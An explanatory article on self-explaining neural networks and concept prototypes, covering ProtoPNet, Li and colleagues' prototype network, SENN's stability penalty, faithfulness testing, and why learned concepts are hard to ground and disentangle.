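# Learning concept prototypes for self-explaining neural networks

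## What a self-explaining network and a prototype are

In a self-explaining neural network, the explanation for a prediction is part of the computation that produces it. An ordinary neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as the name of a bird, through millions of multiplications and additions whose intermediate results rarely mean anything to a person. A self-explaining network first converts the input into a small set of quantities that people should be able to interpret, then computes the prediction from them by a simple rule, usually a weighted sum. The quantities may measure how strongly a learned concept is present in the input, or how closely the input resembles a prototype, which is a typical example or a part of one. People who classify images for a living reason in a similar way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *This Looks Like That*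 that radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other terms for "self-interpretable". Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) report in *Interpretability and Explainability* that machine-learning researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. They adopt Cynthia Rudin's distinction between building a model that people can follow and adding an explanation afterwards to one they can't.

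### Two explanations of one photograph

Suppose a network receives a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker and outputs the correct species. A post hoc explanation is a second calculation added to the finished network. A saliency map, for example, estimates how much each pixel affected the output and marks the influential pixels in colour. If the map marks the bird's head, a person still has to guess whether the red crown or the beak made the difference. The map is also open to doubt, because another post hoc method can mark different pixels in the same photograph. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, warn that it may be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one classification, none of them the correct reason for it.

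ProtoPNet, the network that Chen and colleagues built, stores a set of small patches from training photographs for each species. For the woodpecker photograph, it computes a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored red-bellied woodpecker head, and of 4.392 between the wing and a stored wing. It adds up the weighted similarity scores for each species and outputs the species with the highest total. The weighted scores in that total show why the network answered "red-bellied woodpecker".

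According to Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, post hoc methods need no retraining and don't affect accuracy, but may miss the true reason for a prediction. A built-in explanation stays closer to the decision, but it may reduce accuracy and requires designing the network for it from the start. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concede in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that a post hoc explanation may be the only option for a network that already exists.

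### Encoders, latent space and backbones

Comparing two images pixel by pixel works badly. Shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the right changes many of its pixels, although a reader still sees the same 7. Networks therefore compare features computed from the pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) describes most deep networks as two functions in sequence: a feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier turns that list into a prediction. The feature extractor is also called the encoder, and the list is the input's feature vector. If the list has 40 numbers, each input is a point in a 40-dimensional space, called the latent space. The distance between two points measures how different the two inputs are. Training tends to place inputs of the same class near each other.

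In the digit network of Li and colleagues, an encoder compresses an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, to 40 numbers, and a decoder turns 40 numbers back into an image. Together they form an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input by minimising the squared difference between the original image and the reconstruction. Forty numbers cannot store every pixel, so the encoder must keep what the decoder needs to redraw the digit. The decoder also helps with explanation because it can turn any point in the latent space, the space of these 40-number codes, into an image, even a point that no training image maps to.

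For photographs, researchers usually build on the feature-extracting layers of an existing network, called the backbone, instead of training an encoder from scratch. Most backbones have been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Chen and colleagues added two small layers to their backbones, and the combined layers reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph, so parts of images can be compared as well as whole images.

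### Concepts and prototypes

A concept is a learned feature meant to stand for something a person can recognise. Its activation is one number per input, which is higher when the feature is more strongly present. Training produces these numbers but no names for them. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) defines a concept as a frequent or relevant pattern in the training data, which may mean more or less to a person, and a prototype as the vector that represents this pattern in latent space. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, uses "prototype" more loosely for a reference that represents a concept or a class, which can be an actual training sample, the centre of a class or a learned vector. A part-prototype represents only part of an input, such as a bird's head, and a network can compare it with each of the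 49 cells in the grid and keep the best match.

Grounding means giving a concept a meaning that a person can grasp, and prototypes are one way to do it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained SENN, a network that multiplies concept activations by relevance scores, on handwritten digits with only a few concepts. To find out what Concept 3 stood for, they made a grid of the training images that activated it most. The images seemed to share diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. The grid for Concept 4 held mainly stylised 2s. If h_i(x) is the activation of concept i on input x, the prototypes of concept i are the few training inputs with the largest h_i(x).

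The grid shows only examples of a concept, so a person has to infer the property they share and could pick a different one from the one the network learned, say the flat bar at the top of a 7. SENN calculates its prediction from the concept activations and uses the example images only to illustrate them afterwards, whereas ProtoPNet uses the prototypes themselves in the calculation. Le and colleagues describe the general form of such a prototype network in three steps. An encoder f turns the input x into z = f(x), a comparison S gives a score s_k = S(z, p_k) for each prototype p_k, and a function g turns the scores into the prediction. The simpler g is, the more easily a person can trace a prediction back to the prototypes.

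Researchers obtain prototypes in four main ways:

- They select training examples, such as the images that activate a concept most strongly, and display them as they are.
- They have the network learn a vector in latent space and decode that vector into an image.
- They have the network learn a vector and then replace it with the nearest feature vector from the training data, a step known as projection, so that a real image or patch stands behind it.
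- They group the feature vectors of the training data into clusters and take the centre of each cluster, which is the average of its members.

Selection and projection both give a real image that someone can inspect. A decoded image may not resemble any training example, and its clarity depends on the decoder. A cluster centre is an average and rarely matches any input, so Boubekki and Clemmensen show the training patches closest to it.

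Their work also suggests that the distinction between post hoc and self-explaining networks is small. They prove that an ordinary image classifier already has the form of a self-explaining network if it averages its grid of feature vectors and then applies a linear classifier. Such a classifier has one weight vector per class. Multiplying the averaged features by that vector gives the same result as multiplying each cell by it and then averaging, so one can treat the weight vector as a prototype and each product as a similarity score. But the weight vectors are poor prototypes. Across three image datasets, their average cosine similarity to the features of their own class was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. Centres from k-means, a standard clustering method, reached 0.79 to 0.93. Classifying with these centres instead of the weight vectors reduced accuracy on bird photographs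 only slightly, from 79.1% to 78.6%. A network can therefore have the form of a self-explaining network even if its prototypes represent their classes poorly. Le and colleagues reach a similar view from the medical literature. They judge that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a network more interpretable than a linear classifier, and that interpretability depends on how people constrain, ground and validate the prototypes.

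### Correct, faithful and understandable

People often confuse the questions of whether a prediction is right, whether its explanation is faithful, and whether a person understands the explanation. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. Researchers run the network on images held out of training and count the correct answers. The network can still get the right answer for a bad reason. Le and colleagues describe prototypes in medical networks that respond to text markers on radiographs instead of signs of disease. A faithful explanation would show the marker, and a doctor would have good reason to distrust the network however many cases it got right.

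*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can convince people regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) includes this in its definition of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

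Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and perform better, although no highlight had anything to do with the model's calculation. A more direct test is erasure, in which researchers delete the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather measure how faithful it is.

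A self-explaining network's explanation is part of its calculation, but Jacovi and Goldberg still treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, a set of weights that a network assigns to parts of its input. Researchers had taken these weights for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on them. In a prototype network, the weighted similarity scores do add up to the total that decides the prediction, but the network compares vectors, while a person sees a picture. Each cell in a deep network's grid depends on a large area of the image, which overlaps with the areas of neighbouring cells. A score that seems to belong to the woodpecker's head may therefore depend on pixels outside the box around the head, a risk that Le and colleagues raise for medical images.

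Few researchers have tested whether these explanations are faithful. In 2021 Wickramanayake and colleagues found that, among the designs they reviewed, only Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had run experiments on faithfulness. In 2026 Le and colleagues analysed 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of the 26 that offered explanations through parts or cases, four tested whether the explanations were faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for language models, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

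Testing whether people understand an explanation requires experiments with them, and La Rosa would run these only after a method has shown some connection to the network's real decision process. According to La Rosa, users' satisfaction depends more on their beliefs than on how precisely the explanation captures the network's behaviour. Users can also misunderstand a faithful explanation. For example, they may think the similarity score for the woodpecker's head depends on the shape of the beak when it depends on the head's colour.

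### Three recurring datasets

MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, each showing a single centred handwritten digit. Li and colleagues used 55,000 of them for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Their prototype network reached 99.22% accuracy on the test images and a comparable ordinary network reached 99.23%, so accuracy on MNIST barely distinguishes one design from another.

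CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The objects vary in pose and background, so a typical cat is much harder to pick out, or to draw with a decoder, than a typical 7.

CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird and marks on the positions of its body parts. The dataset suits part-prototypes because many of the species differ only in details such as the pattern on a wing. The marks let researchers check whether a prototype that appears to represent a head does match heads. The task is also far harder than reading digits. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's experiments, the same type of ordinary network scored 99.4% on MNIST and 79.1% on the birds. Some researchers crop the photographs to the box before training and others use them whole, so accuracy figures are comparable only if the cropping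 was the same.

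## The first two designs, 2018

Prototype classifiers are older than deep networks. In learning vector quantisation, one of the earliest, each class has one or more prototypes. During training, the prototype nearest to an example moves closer if both belong to the same class and further away if they don't. Li and colleagues built prototypes into a deep network so that it could compare examples with prototypes using learned features instead of raw pixels or hand-designed features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, credits them with doing this first for images. Their paper appeared online in October 2017 and at a conference in 2018, the year Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published SENN.

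### A network that measures distances to prototypes

In the digit network of Li and colleagues, the classifier receives only the encoder's 40-number code, z. It also stores m prototype vectors, p_1 to p_m, each 40 numbers long, and computes the prediction in three steps:

1. The prototype layer computes the squared distance ‖z − p_j‖² from the code to each prototype.
2. A weight matrix W turns the distances into one score per class. The score of class k is v_k = Σ_j W_kj ‖z − p_j‖².
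3. The softmax function, exp(v_k) / Σ_c exp(v_c), turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The decoder can draw each prototype as an image at any point in training.

If each class had one prototype, with a weight of −1 between that prototype and its own class and all other weights set to 0, the network would choose the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues instead let training set the weights, because people rarely know in advance how many prototypes a class needs. They used 15 prototypes for the ten digits.

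The learned weights mostly followed the same pattern. The prototype that looks like a 0 had a weight of −25.66 for class 0, while its weights for the other digits lay between −1.77 and 6.16. An image's score for class 0 therefore falls steeply as its distance from this prototype grows. The network classifies largely by elimination, since large distances lower the scores of the wrong classes and leave the right class with the highest score.

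One prototype that looks like a 2 was an exception. Its weight for class 2 was only −2.69, compared with −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8. Li and colleagues point out that hiding its tail turns it into a 7, and joining two of its ends turns it into an 8. Someone who saw the picture without the weights would misread the explanation as evidence of a 2.

### The loss and the two prototype terms

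Training minimises the sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification error, the average of −log(probability of the correct class). The other three terms need some notation. Let x_i be one of n training images, z_i its code and x̂_i the decoder's reconstruction. Then:

- R = (1/n) Σ_i ‖x̂_i − x_i‖², the reconstruction error
- R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − z_i‖², the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest training image
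- R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖z_i − p_j‖², the average squared distance from a training image to its nearest prototype

R₁ pulls each prototype towards some training image. A continuous decoder maps nearby codes to similar images, so the decoded prototype should look like a real image. R₂ pulls the training images into clusters around the prototypes, so that every image has a prototype close by.

R₁ and R₂ look alike but prevent different failures. For example, suppose a one-dimensional latent space has two prototypes and four training images, at 0, 1, 9 and 10. Prototypes at 0 and 1 make R₁ zero, but the images at 9 and 10 have no prototype nearby, so R₂ is 36.25. R₂ reaches its minimum of 0.25 with prototypes at 0.5 and 9.5, where there are no training images. Prototypes at 0 and 10 keep R₁ at zero and raise R₂ only to 0.5.

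Computing R₁ exactly would require comparing every prototype with the whole training set at every step. Li and colleagues compared them only with the current random batch, which held 250 images in the digit experiment. They set λ, λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.05 and trained the autoencoder and the classifier together.

On MNIST, replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary layer raised accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, to 99.24%. The decoded prototypes were sharp, and the three 6s among them differed in the angle and shape of the loop. For a test image of a 6, these three were the closest of the 15 prototypes, and the network assigned class 6 a probability of 99.99%.

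In a second experiment, the network had to identify which of 11 angles a computer-rendered car was seen from, using 64-by-64-pixel images. The prototype network reached 93.5% accuracy and a comparable network without the decoder and prototype layer reached 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. Li and colleagues also removed the two prototype terms, R₁ and R₂, separately and together, and judged the effects by looking at the decoded prototypes. Without R₁, the prototypes did not look like real images, whether or not R₂ was kept. When only R₂ was removed, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer represented the full range of inputs.

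The third dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten types of clothing. The network scored 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% that the dataset's website gave for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

### Why decoded prototypes failed on photographs

The clothing prototypes had lost stripes, collars and texture, and all 11 car prototypes had the same average colour. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned which details the task does not need. Colour does not help determine a car's angle, so ignoring it does no harm, but identifying a bird's species may require such details.

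The loss function probably explains the missing detail. If many images have nearly the same code but differ in colour or background, the decoder has to draw almost the same picture for all of them, and the picture with the smallest average squared error is their average. The average of several similar, centred 7s still looks like a 7, but the average of cats in different poses and rooms is a blur. The prototype's position can make this worse, because R₁ pulls it towards a training image without placing it exactly on one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* warns of a related problem with prototypes built by averaging training examples, since an average position in latent space may not correspond to any realistic image.

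Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. They were promoting ProtoPNet as a replacement, but three of them had also designed the earlier network. ProtoPNet has no decoder, and they say that removing it made training easier and improved both explanations and accuracy. *AutoProtoNet* (2022), which describes a network that learns classes from a few examples, reports that decoded prototypes of small photographs were also generally too blurry for a person to judge whether the network had learned a class well. It attributes part of the problem to the photographs' low resolution.

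### From a linear model to SENN

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from a model that people already know how to read, linear regression:

f(x) = θ_0 + θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_n x_n

Here f is the whole model, x_1 to x_n are the inputs and the θs are fixed coefficients. They say people can interpret the model because the inputs are observed quantities, each coefficient gives the direction and size of one input's effect, and the model only adds the terms, so a reader can consider each term separately. They planned to make the model more powerful in stages while keeping these properties.

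They first let the coefficients depend on the input, so that f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) x_i (leaving out the constant), and used a neural network to compute θ(x). This makes the model nearly as powerful as any deep network but, as they acknowledge, no easier to interpret, because the network could give two almost identical inputs completely different coefficients. They therefore required θ(x) to change slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one near each input.

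Next they replaced the raw inputs with concepts. People do not recognise a digit pixel by pixel but by its strokes, so a second function, h, turns the input into a small number k of concept activations:

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) h_i(x)

Each h_i can add up part of the input, apply an expert-designed feature detector, measure the distance to a prototype or be a learned feature, depending on the designer's choice. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) observe in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* that if h measures distances to prototypes and θ is constant, the model has the form of Li and colleagues' network. Wickramanayake and colleagues accordingly describe SENN as a generalised version of that network. In a classifier, each concept has a separate relevance score for each class.

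Finally, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed functions other than a sum to combine the terms. Their general definition of a self-explaining model is f(x) = g(θ_1(x)h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x)), with five conditions:

- **P1.** g is monotone and completely additively separable, which means that it adds up a separate function of each term and contains no interactions between terms.
- **P2.** Raising any term z_i = θ_i(x)h_i(x) never lowers the output, or ∂g/∂z_i ≥ 0.
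- **P3.** h locally bounds the changes in θ. For every input x₀ there are a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.
- **P4.** Each h_i(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- **P5.** k is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the set of k pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)), where h_i(x) is an activation and θ_i(x) is its relevance score. SENN is the version in which a neural network computes θ.

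A plain sum, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in all their experiments, automatically satisfies P1 and P2. They leave P4 and P5 to whoever applies the method, so the definition assumes that the concepts are interpretable and provides no way to check whether they are.

### Deriving the stability penalty

P3 needs a training penalty. If θ were constant, f would be a linear function of the concepts, and θ would be its gradient with respect to them, ∇ₕf. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to behave like this gradient near each input. They found that hard to enforce directly, so they used the chain rule to turn it into a condition on the gradient with respect to the input:

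∇ₓf = ∇ₕf · Jₕ(x)

Jₕ(x), the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of every concept with respect to every input number. Putting θ(x) in the place of ∇ₕf gives the condition ∇ₓf(x) ≈ θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), where ᵀ turns the column of relevance scores into a row for the multiplication. The penalty is the size of the mismatch:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Standard software can compute every quantity in this expression by automatic differentiation.

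The product rule shows what the penalty measures. When f is a sum, its gradient is Σ_i θ_i∇h_i + Σ_i h_i∇θ_i. The term θᵀJₕ equals Σ_i θ_i∇h_i, so subtracting it leaves

L_θ = ‖Σ_i h_i(x)∇θ_i(x)‖

The penalty is therefore zero when the relevance scores do not change around x. It does not limit how quickly the concept activations change, a gap that Zheng and colleagues later exploited.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper thought the design only moved the problem to θ, the network that produces the relevance scores. Nobody can read that network, so a person learns which concepts counted but not why. The reviewer added that stability near one input does not help anyone compare that input with the rest of the data. The design supports the first complaint, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave most of the computing power to θ. In their CIFAR-10 model, θ had five convolutional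 layers and h had two. They openly accepted that their explanations were local, arguing that a model simple enough to read as a whole would lose too much capacity.

### Three requirements for concepts

The full training loss has three parts:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

L_y measures the classification error against the correct label y, and L_h measures how far the reconstruction x̂ differs from the input. The weights λ and ξ set the strength of the stability and reconstruction penalties, respectively. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require learned concepts to have fidelity, diversity and grounding, and L_h addresses fidelity.

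Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Training h as the encoder of an autoencoder is meant to achieve this. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that a good reconstruction does not make the features interpretable. Measuring whether the reconstruction preserves the right information would already require detailed knowledge of the interpretable features in the data.

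Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts can represent each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola encourage it through sparsity, which keeps most concepts inactive for any one input. Their paper leaves some doubt about how, because the loss multiplies the reconstruction error by ξ, but in the appendix they call ξ the sparsity strength and set it to 0.00002. Two papers that build on SENN, *C-SENN* (2022) and *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), use only the reconstruction error in this part of the loss. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about a student project that rebuilt SENN, omarelb instead adds a sparsity term to the reconstruction error. omarelb also points out that sparsity limits how many concepts are active but does not keep their meanings separate. One concept could still mix a digit's thickness with its roundness.

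Grounding is necessary because SENN's concepts come without names. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, contrast this with concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict concepts that people have defined and labelled in the training data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call grounding the more subjective requirement and make three proposals for it:

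- **Top examples.** Show the l training inputs with the highest activation h_i(x), for some small number l.
- **Synthetic inputs.** Construct an input that activates concept i and no other, by maximising h_i(x) − Σ_{j≠i} h_j(x).
- **Learned filters.** Display the weights that compute the concept, such as the filters of a convolutional network, which respond to small visual patterns.

SENN's experiments tested only the top examples. Constructing synthetic inputs could help to separate two concepts that usually occur together, because the process penalises the activation of other concepts. But Li and colleagues had already criticised the related technique of constructing images that maximise a network's response. These images tend to be grey and hard to interpret, and the constraints that researchers add to make them look natural also affect what the images show. It would also be hard to represent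 concepts by their filters in SENN's digit model, because its last layer mixes the outputs of many filters into each concept.

### An example with three concepts

Suppose that a SENN distinguishes 7s from 9s using three concepts, and that someone has looked at their top examples and named them "diagonal stroke", "closed loop" and "flat top bar". All the numbers here are invented. For an image of a 7, the network computes:

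| Concept | Activation h | Relevance θ for 7 | Contribution θh to 7 | Relevance θ for 9 | Contribution θh to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Flat top bar | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.7 | | 0.9 |

Softmax turns the totals of 2.7 and 0.9 into a probability of about 86% for 7. The closed loop has the largest relevance score in magnitude for the 7, −3.0, but the image contains almost no loop, so the concept lowers the total by only 0.3. A concept's contribution is the product θh, so both numbers are needed to judge it. As omarelb notes, a positive relevance score lowers the total if the activation is negative.

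The example also shows why the stability penalty matters. Suppose a slightly shifted copy of the 7 has activations of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.8. With the same relevance scores, its total for 7 would be 2.6. Without the penalty, the network could instead assign relevance scores of 0, 3.0 and 2.9, for a total of 2.68. The prediction would hardly change, but the diagonal stroke would no longer count and a closed loop would be evidence for a 7.

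The prototypes of "diagonal stroke" are the l training images for which h gives that concept the highest activation. Suppose two 7s have the highest activations, 0.97 and 0.95, followed by a slanted 1 at 0.90. With l = 2, the prototypes are the two 7s. Relevance scores and predictions don't affect the choice.

Both 7s also have a flat top bar, so the right name is as uncertain as it was for Concept 3. Suppose the three activations are 0.97, 0.05 and 0.93 for the higher-scoring 7, and 0.90, 0.02 and 0.03 for the slanted 1. Applying the formula for synthetic inputs to these real images gives the 7 a score of 0.97 − 0.05 − 0.93 = −0.01 and the 1 a score of 0.85. The formula would therefore select the 1, whose plain stroke makes the concept's meaning much clearer.

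### Accuracy, faithfulness and stability

The MNIST model whose explanations Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show had an accuracy of 99.03%. Accuracy was 99.11% with no stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried, λ = 1. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 78.56%, which they considered on par with other models of its size.

Their third accuracy figure comes from COMPAS, a dataset about people in the US criminal justice system. Its labels are scores from a company's secret algorithm for predicting whether someone will reoffend. SENN reached 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%. For COMPAS and the other tabular datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set h(x) = x, so the "concepts" were the original columns of the table. The gain of about 3.5 percentage points therefore shows the benefit of letting coefficients vary between people but doesn't measure the effect of learning concepts.

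They tested faithfulness by erasure, removing one feature or concept at a time, and measured how closely the drops in the predicted class's probability correlated with the relevance scores. SENN suits this test because setting θ_i to zero removes concept i cleanly, whereas with an ordinary network, removing part of an image means painting it black or filling it with average values. The test is also easier for SENN to pass, because setting θ_i to zero subtracts exactly θ_i h_i from the class score, so some agreement with θ_i follows from the formula.

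For stability they searched the neighbourhood of an input for the point where the explanation changed most, relative to the change in what the explanation refers to:

L̂(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

For SENN, the explanation e(x) is the vector of relevance scores θ(x). Post hoc methods explain raw inputs, so x replaces h(x) in the denominator. A lower value means a more stable explanation. The comparison included saliency maps and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On a conference poster, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the values for one handwritten 7:

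| Method | L̂ |
|---|---|
| SENN | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 |
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 1.35 |
| Gradient × input | 1.36 |
| Saliency map | 1.45 |
| Occlusion | 1.66 |
| LIME | 6.23 |

SENN also did consistently better across whole datasets. The post hoc methods were indeed unstable. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) altered a photograph of a bull mastiff in a way people could barely see. The network's probability for the breed moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different.

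The size of SENN's advantage is harder to interpret. SENN was trained with a penalty on changes in θ, which are what the measure tracks, and the measure compares those changes with changes in concepts instead of pixels. It also ignores the concept activations, which are half of SENN's explanation. If a small alteration to the input changes the activations a great deal but leaves θ unchanged, L̂ is zero although the user sees different concepts. The search for worst cases, however, put SENN at a disadvantage. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search for SENN's worst case, but had to use trial and error for the post hoc methods, with 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the others.

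Whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. In their paper on robustness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a network that reacts to background noise in an image. Someone debugging the network would want the explanation to include the noise, even if that makes it unstable. Someone trying to understand what generally distinguishes the classes would want only the features that the network uses consistently.

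### How they judged clarity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured faithfulness and stability numerically, but had no numerical measure of whether people could understand the concepts. They looked at the top examples for each concept and described what they saw, such as the diagonal strokes of Concept 3 on MNIST. They did not ask other people to name the concepts or test whether two viewers would choose the same name.

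The CIFAR-10 concepts were less like the parts of objects a person might mention. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe them as dominated by conspicuous colours and patterns, with stripes and vertical lines in Concept 5. They also show a deer that the network classified as a ship, and suggest that the blue background caused the error, because blue is evidence against "deer" in the explanation. A useful explanation should reveal this kind of error, but their account depends on having interpreted the concept correctly from a handful of pictures.

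## Why good concept prototypes proved hard to find, 2019 to 2021

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had judged SENN's concepts by looking at a few of them. In 2020 four graduate students, Elbaghdadi, Hussain, Hoenes and Bardarov, rebuilt the network to check whether its results held up. Elbaghdadi, posting online as omarelb, writes that the public code seemed to have a major bug, so they started from scratch and followed the paper.

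The students' SENN came close to the original's accuracy, scoring 98.9% on MNIST (originally 99.03%) and 80.9% on COMPAS (originally 82.02%). The stability penalty reduced accuracy more than the paper had suggested. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, MNIST accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points between no penalty and the strongest one, and the students found a significantly larger drop. The explanations were the biggest disappointment. The students had trouble finding any that made sense, and those they found were not typical of what the network produced. omarelb describes one concept as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke, and admits that reading such explanations takes some imagination.

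This was a course project on two simple datasets, and only the MNIST experiments tested learned concepts, because the concepts on COMPAS are the columns of the table. The students also judged the explanations by eye, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had. They thought it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid on this evidence. Still, their complaint is about how often good explanations occur, which readers can't judge from a paper that shows a handful of good ones.

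### Moving a 9's concepts towards a 2's

A year earlier, Zheng and colleagues had found a more specific fault in a SENN trained with 12 concepts on MNIST. Small changes to an image could alter its explanation but not its predicted class. In their main example, a slightly altered 9 still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but its concept activations had moved close to those of a 2. Across the test set, altered images typically had concept activations closer to those of some other digit than ordinary images have to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

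The relevance scores hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the network had received a 2, and did not explain why they didn't. But SENN's definition allows the concept activations to jump while the relevance scores stay nearly the same. Condition P3 limits changes in the relevance scores only relative to changes in the activations, so a jump in the activations makes the condition easier to meet. The training penalty doesn't restrict the activations either.

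Suppose, for example, that two concepts both have a relevance score of 2 for class 9. An image with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a total of 2.0. If a small change to the image swaps the two activations, the total and the relevance scores stay the same, but a user would see an explanation based on a different concept, with different prototypes.

The digit network of Li and colleagues shows the problem most clearly. Its weights don't depend on the input, so it gets a perfect 0 on the stability measure for every image. Zheng and colleagues could still alter an image of a 2 so that its nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, while the network still classified it as a 2. The prototype given as the explanation would then no longer support the classification.

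These changes came from a deliberate search, and random noise may do much less harm. The experiments also covered only MNIST. Zheng and colleagues suggested training on altered images or limiting how fast h can change with the input.

### What top examples and sparsity leave open

Even a stable concept can be hard to interpret from its top examples, because they come from only one end of its range. Suppose a concept measures stroke thickness. The highest activations might come from heavily inked 0s and 8s, and a viewer could reasonably call the concept "closed loop". The lowest activations would rule that name out if they included thin 0s and 8s along with thin 1s. omarelb calls the choice of the highest activations arbitrary for this reason. Showing the lowest ones instead would lead people to interpret the same concept differently.

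Even extreme sparsity does not give each concept a single meaning. A network could have one concept for thick, round digits and another for thin, angular ones. Each image would activate only one concept, yet both concepts would mix thickness with shape.

A deeper difficulty is that many sets of concepts can fit the data equally well. SENN's own formula shows this. Let h₁ measure slant and h₂ measure thickness, and replace them with their sum and difference:

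h′₁ = h₁ + h₂ and h′₂ = h₁ − h₂

If the two activations are replaced by their sum and difference, and the relevance scores change to θ′₁ = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and θ′₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂)/2, every prediction stays the same. For example, an image with a slant of 3, a thickness of 1 and relevance scores of 2 and 1 has a total of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The new activations are 4 and 2, the new relevance scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and the total is again 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7.

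The same holds for any invertible matrix A, with h′ = Ah and θ′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ. The classification error does not change, because θ′ᵀh′ = θᵀh, and neither does the stability penalty, because θ′ᵀJₕ′ = θᵀA⁻¹AJₕ = θᵀJₕ. The reconstruction error also stays the same, because the decoder can undo the multiplication by A before it draws the image. Only a sparsity term in SENN's loss could make slant and thickness score better than their sum and difference, and only if slant and thickness happened to be sparser. The top examples of the sum would be digits that are both slanted and thick, and a viewer could not find one name for them.

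### The theorem on disentanglement

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that requiring concepts to be statistically independent is not enough to exclude sums and differences. Researchers had roughly hoped it would be enough for disentanglement, which means arranging features so that each captures a single factor of variation, such as slant.

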